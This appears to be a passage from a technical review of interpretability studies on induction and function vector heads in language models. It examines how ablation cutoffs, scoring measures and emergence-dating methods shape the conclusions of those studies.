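In Gemma-2-9b, removing 20 random heads does slightly more damage than removing the top 20. At 30 heads, targeted removal leaves the probability about ten times lower than random removal does. The model has 672 heads, so a study that removed the top 3% would stop at 20 and find no sign that the top heads matter more than random ones. By 100 heads, either kind of removal eliminates most of the effect, and the difference between them is smaller again.

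The collapse between 20 and 30 removed heads has at least two possible explanations. One or more of the heads ranked 21 to 30 could be especially important, or the damage could build up until the remaining heads can no longer compensate. Removing only the heads ranked 21 to 30 would help distinguish these explanations.

In the base version of Mistral-7B, the direction of the effect changes as more heads are removed. The probability starts at 0.0006, falls to 0.0003 after ten removals, rises to 0.0012 after 40 and then falls to 0.0001 after 100. These values are all below 0.002, the probability each word would get from guessing evenly among the 500 words. Mistral barely performs the task even before any heads are removed, so its changes are weaker evidence about induction heads than Gemma's.

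A second task asked models to reproduce lists of 14 letters after seeing examples. Bajaj and colleagues measured how often a model followed one recalled letter with the next letter in the list:

| Model | Heads removed | Highest-scoring heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 25 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
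| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

In Qwen, a study could find a small effect with a cutoff of 25 heads, a complete and specific failure with 50, or more damage from random heads with 100. Results vary widely across the 50 prompts, with standard deviations of up to 0.50, so small differences between the groups are weak evidence, but the difference at 50 heads is too large to be explained by this variation.

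The random controls exclude the 300 highest-scoring heads. This keeps induction heads out of the control group, but the study then compares the strongest heads with weak ones. In Gemma, the control heads come from the lowest-scoring 55%. A useful additional control would remove an equal number of heads ranked just below the cutoff. If removing them caused similar damage, the cutoff would be separating heads that do much the same thing.

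In the word-list task, removing 100 random heads raised the probability of the correct next word in every model except the base version of Gemma. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.001 to 0.009. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of these heads normally oppose or dilute the recall of the next word. Researchers should therefore compare targeted removal with both the intact model and the random control.

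The last part of the sweep may also be unreliable. For three of the four base models, the random-removal results for 150 heads match those for 250 to five decimal places, and the results for 200 match those for 300. This would be unlikely if each step removed more heads that affected the output. The values up to 100 don't have this problem, but the unusually high induction scores in this study make it uncertain whether another scoring procedure would lead to the same removal order.

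### Sparing function vector heads

Heads that score highly for induction may affect a task through another mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt distinguished induction heads from function vector heads, which summarise the task. To calculate a head's function vector score, they averaged its output over prompts that demonstrated a task correctly. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled answers and replaced the head's output with that average. The score is how much this helped the model produce the right answer.

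Researchers removed between 1% and 20% of heads in 12 models and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, but less than removing function vector heads. The effects of removing induction heads and function vector heads became more similar as they removed more heads.

A second experiment removed only induction heads outside the top 2% for function vector score. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing these heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads outside the top 2% for induction score still did a lot of damage. This suggests that much of the damage in the first experiment came from heads that scored highly on both measures.

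The percentage of heads removed matters here because few heads rank near the top on both measures. In seven of the 12 models, no head is in the top 2% on both, so removing the top 2% of induction heads removes the same heads with or without the exclusion rule. In those models, the rule can only have an effect when a larger percentage is removed.

Top function vector heads usually fall around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, so in Llama-2-7B most of them would rank about 51st to 102nd. Removing the top 20 induction heads would miss most of them, while removing the top 100 would include many. This explains why the effects of removing induction heads and removing function vector heads converge as more heads are removed, and why ablating 10% of heads doesn't test the same thing as ablating 2%.

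The 2% rule also selects very few heads in small models, which makes the lack of overlap there look stronger than it is. With three heads in each group, as in GPT-2 small, one shared head would give an overlap of 33%. The five models with some overlap have only 5% to 15%, so their groups must all be larger. By calculation, four of the seven models with no overlap have at most three heads in each group.

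Changing the number of spared heads could change the result as well. Top induction heads tend to rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for function vector score. If a researcher spared the top 10% of function vector heads, many of the strongest induction heads would also be spared, and the damage would probably shrink partly for that reason. Yin and Steinhardt spare 2% because earlier work on function vectors used that share, and none of the studies discussed here varies it.

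The choice of measure can affect a study's findings more than the choice of cutoff. Yin and Steinhardt also used Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Different measures can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which kind of head matters more for in-context learning, even when the groups of heads are the same.

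This may help explain the apparent conflict with Crosbie and Shutova. In their pattern tasks, the correct label already appears in the prompt, so copying can help. They didn't measure function vector scores, and their top 1% of heads could include some that use both mechanisms. Repeating their ablations while sparing function vector heads would show how much of the loss comes from induction alone.

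### Counting strong heads during training

Sahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters and 128 heads, one normally and one with HAPAX, their method of ignoring errors on tokens that induction could predict. These made up 31.7% of the training tokens. At some point in training, 12 heads in the ordinary model had induction scores above 0.8, compared with one in the HAPAX model and one in a stricter version that also ignored errors on near-repeats.

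These counts include every head that ever passed the cutoff. Many heads in the ordinary model peaked early and then declined, so a count at the end of training would probably be lower than 12. Two studies using the same cutoff on the same model could get different counts if one uses peak scores and the other uses final scores.

A cutoff as high as 0.8 can also make heads that have weakened modestly look as if they have disappeared. If the correct token's lead in attention logits fell by 1, a head's score would drop from 0.90 to 0.77. With twelve such heads, the count would fall to zero at a cutoff of 0.8 but stay at twelve at a cutoff of 0.4. The reported change from 12 to 1 therefore doesn't show how many heads disappeared and how many only weakened.

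The loss of copying ability also shows up in the whole model's output, which can be measured without choosing a cutoff for individual heads. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model correctly completed 93.7% of repeated random sequences, compared with 13.3% for HAPAX. A control that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%, so having fewer training tokens alone doesn't explain the drop.

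The study's main conclusion also doesn't depend on a cutoff or on which score defines an induction head. Sahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks that require more than simple copying, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries and their capitals. Average accuracy was 20.6% in the ordinary model and 19.5% in HAPAX. When the examples never contained the correct answer, accuracy was 15.1% in the ordinary model and 22.1% in HAPAX. HAPAX therefore developed the ability to learn these tasks from examples despite much weaker copying.

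A cutoff of 0.4 would hide another of their results. They took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from the ordinary model after 5,000 training steps and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. This raised the highest induction score in later layers from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of the heads that responded went on to become top induction heads, which suggests that their initial random weights already favoured this role. Both scores are far below 0.4, so a count of induction heads would be zero with or without the insertion.

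### Dating emergence

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* dates the emergence of induction heads without a cutoff. It fits three straight segments to the induction score over training, for a flat start, a steep rise and a plateau, and takes the point where the first two meet as the emergence date. Earlier studies used the steepest part of a curve or, like *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), the first time a score passed a threshold.

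These methods can give different dates for the same model. Suppose a score stays at zero until step 400, rises steadily to 0.9 at step 1,000 and then levels off. The fitted-line method gives step 400. A cutoff of 0.4 gives step 667, and a cutoff of 0.8 gives step 933.

From 35 models, the study derived a formula for the number of training updates before emergence:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}C^{0.62}}$$

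B is the number of sequences in each training batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. For the Pythia models, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula estimates that the rise begins after about 400 updates. Yin and Steinhardt place the emergence of induction heads in Pythia at around step 1,000 of 143,000. The two estimates are compatible because Yin and Steinhardt looked for high scores, not the start of the rise, and checked only eight checkpoints.

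Both methods date the formation of induction heads to the first 1% of Pythia's training, so the broad conclusion that they form early holds. Function vector heads emerged at around step 16,000, so much later that a different induction cutoff probably wouldn't change which kind of head appears first.

Conclusions about what delays emergence are less secure. When the study changed how many training passages contained repeated pairs of tokens, the start of the rise didn't shift significantly, but fewer repetitions made the rise slower. A slower rise would reach a fixed cutoff later, so the amount of repetition would appear to affect the emergence date if it were measured by a cutoff, but not if it were measured by the start of the rise.

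Models trained with larger batches started to form induction heads after fewer updates but finished with lower scores. A researcher using a high enough cutoff could conclude that these models never formed induction heads, even though the formation date estimated from the fitted curve is early.

The study found no effect of model size on the emergence date, with a p-value of 0.97. The result also held for three other measures, including how often the model predicted the repeated token correctly. All four measures used the same curve-fitting method, so the result hasn't been checked with a fixed cutoff. Larger models have more heads, which could make it more likely that at least one head passes a fixed cutoff early.

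Fixed cutoffs are especially misleading for models that read very short sequences. The study simulated random attention and estimated that a score must reach 0.72 to be clearly above chance when a model can read only four tokens, 0.35 when it can read eight, and 0.16 when it can read 16. A cutoff of 0.4 would therefore accept chance-level heads at four tokens and reject heads well above chance at 16.

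### High-scoring heads that don't copy

Some heads attend to the correct token but make the model less likely to predict it. Sahin and colleagues looked for such heads among the ten with the highest induction scores in each model. They replaced each head's output with its average and measured the change in the probability of the correct token. They did this only at the last position, so that they wouldn't count previous-token heads, which supply information earlier in the sequence, as induction heads.

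Two of the ten heads suppressed the correct token in the ordinary model, compared with six in HAPAX. A direct reading of which tokens each head promoted also found the correct token less often among the top choices of HAPAX's heads.

The difference between six and two is suggestive but small. Assuming the heads are independent, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 17% of the time (Fisher's exact test). HAPAX's ten heads also had lower scores, with no more than one ever scoring above 0.8, which could partly explain their weaker copying. Olsson and colleagues found that copying and prefix matching go together most reliably among the highest-scoring heads.

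A higher cutoff wouldn't reliably remove suppressing heads, since those in Olsson and colleagues' models with more than 16 layers also had high prefix-matching scores. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that a probe based only on attention performed worse than one based on the full head, which fits the view that attention alone misses part of what a head does.

Heads that suppress the correct token can also distort ablation results. Suppose the top ten heads include eight that each raise the probability of the correct token by 0.05 and two that each lower it by 0.10. If their effects add, removing all ten lowers the probability by 0.20, while removing only the eight copying heads lowers it by 0.40. Ablating the top ten would therefore understate the copying heads' contribution by half.

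A researcher can separate the two kinds of head with a second test of each head's output. Sahin and colleagues' ablation measure has a natural cutoff at zero, which divides heads that raise the probability of the correct token from heads that lower it. Heads that score very close to zero would still be hard to classify, and the result could change on another task.
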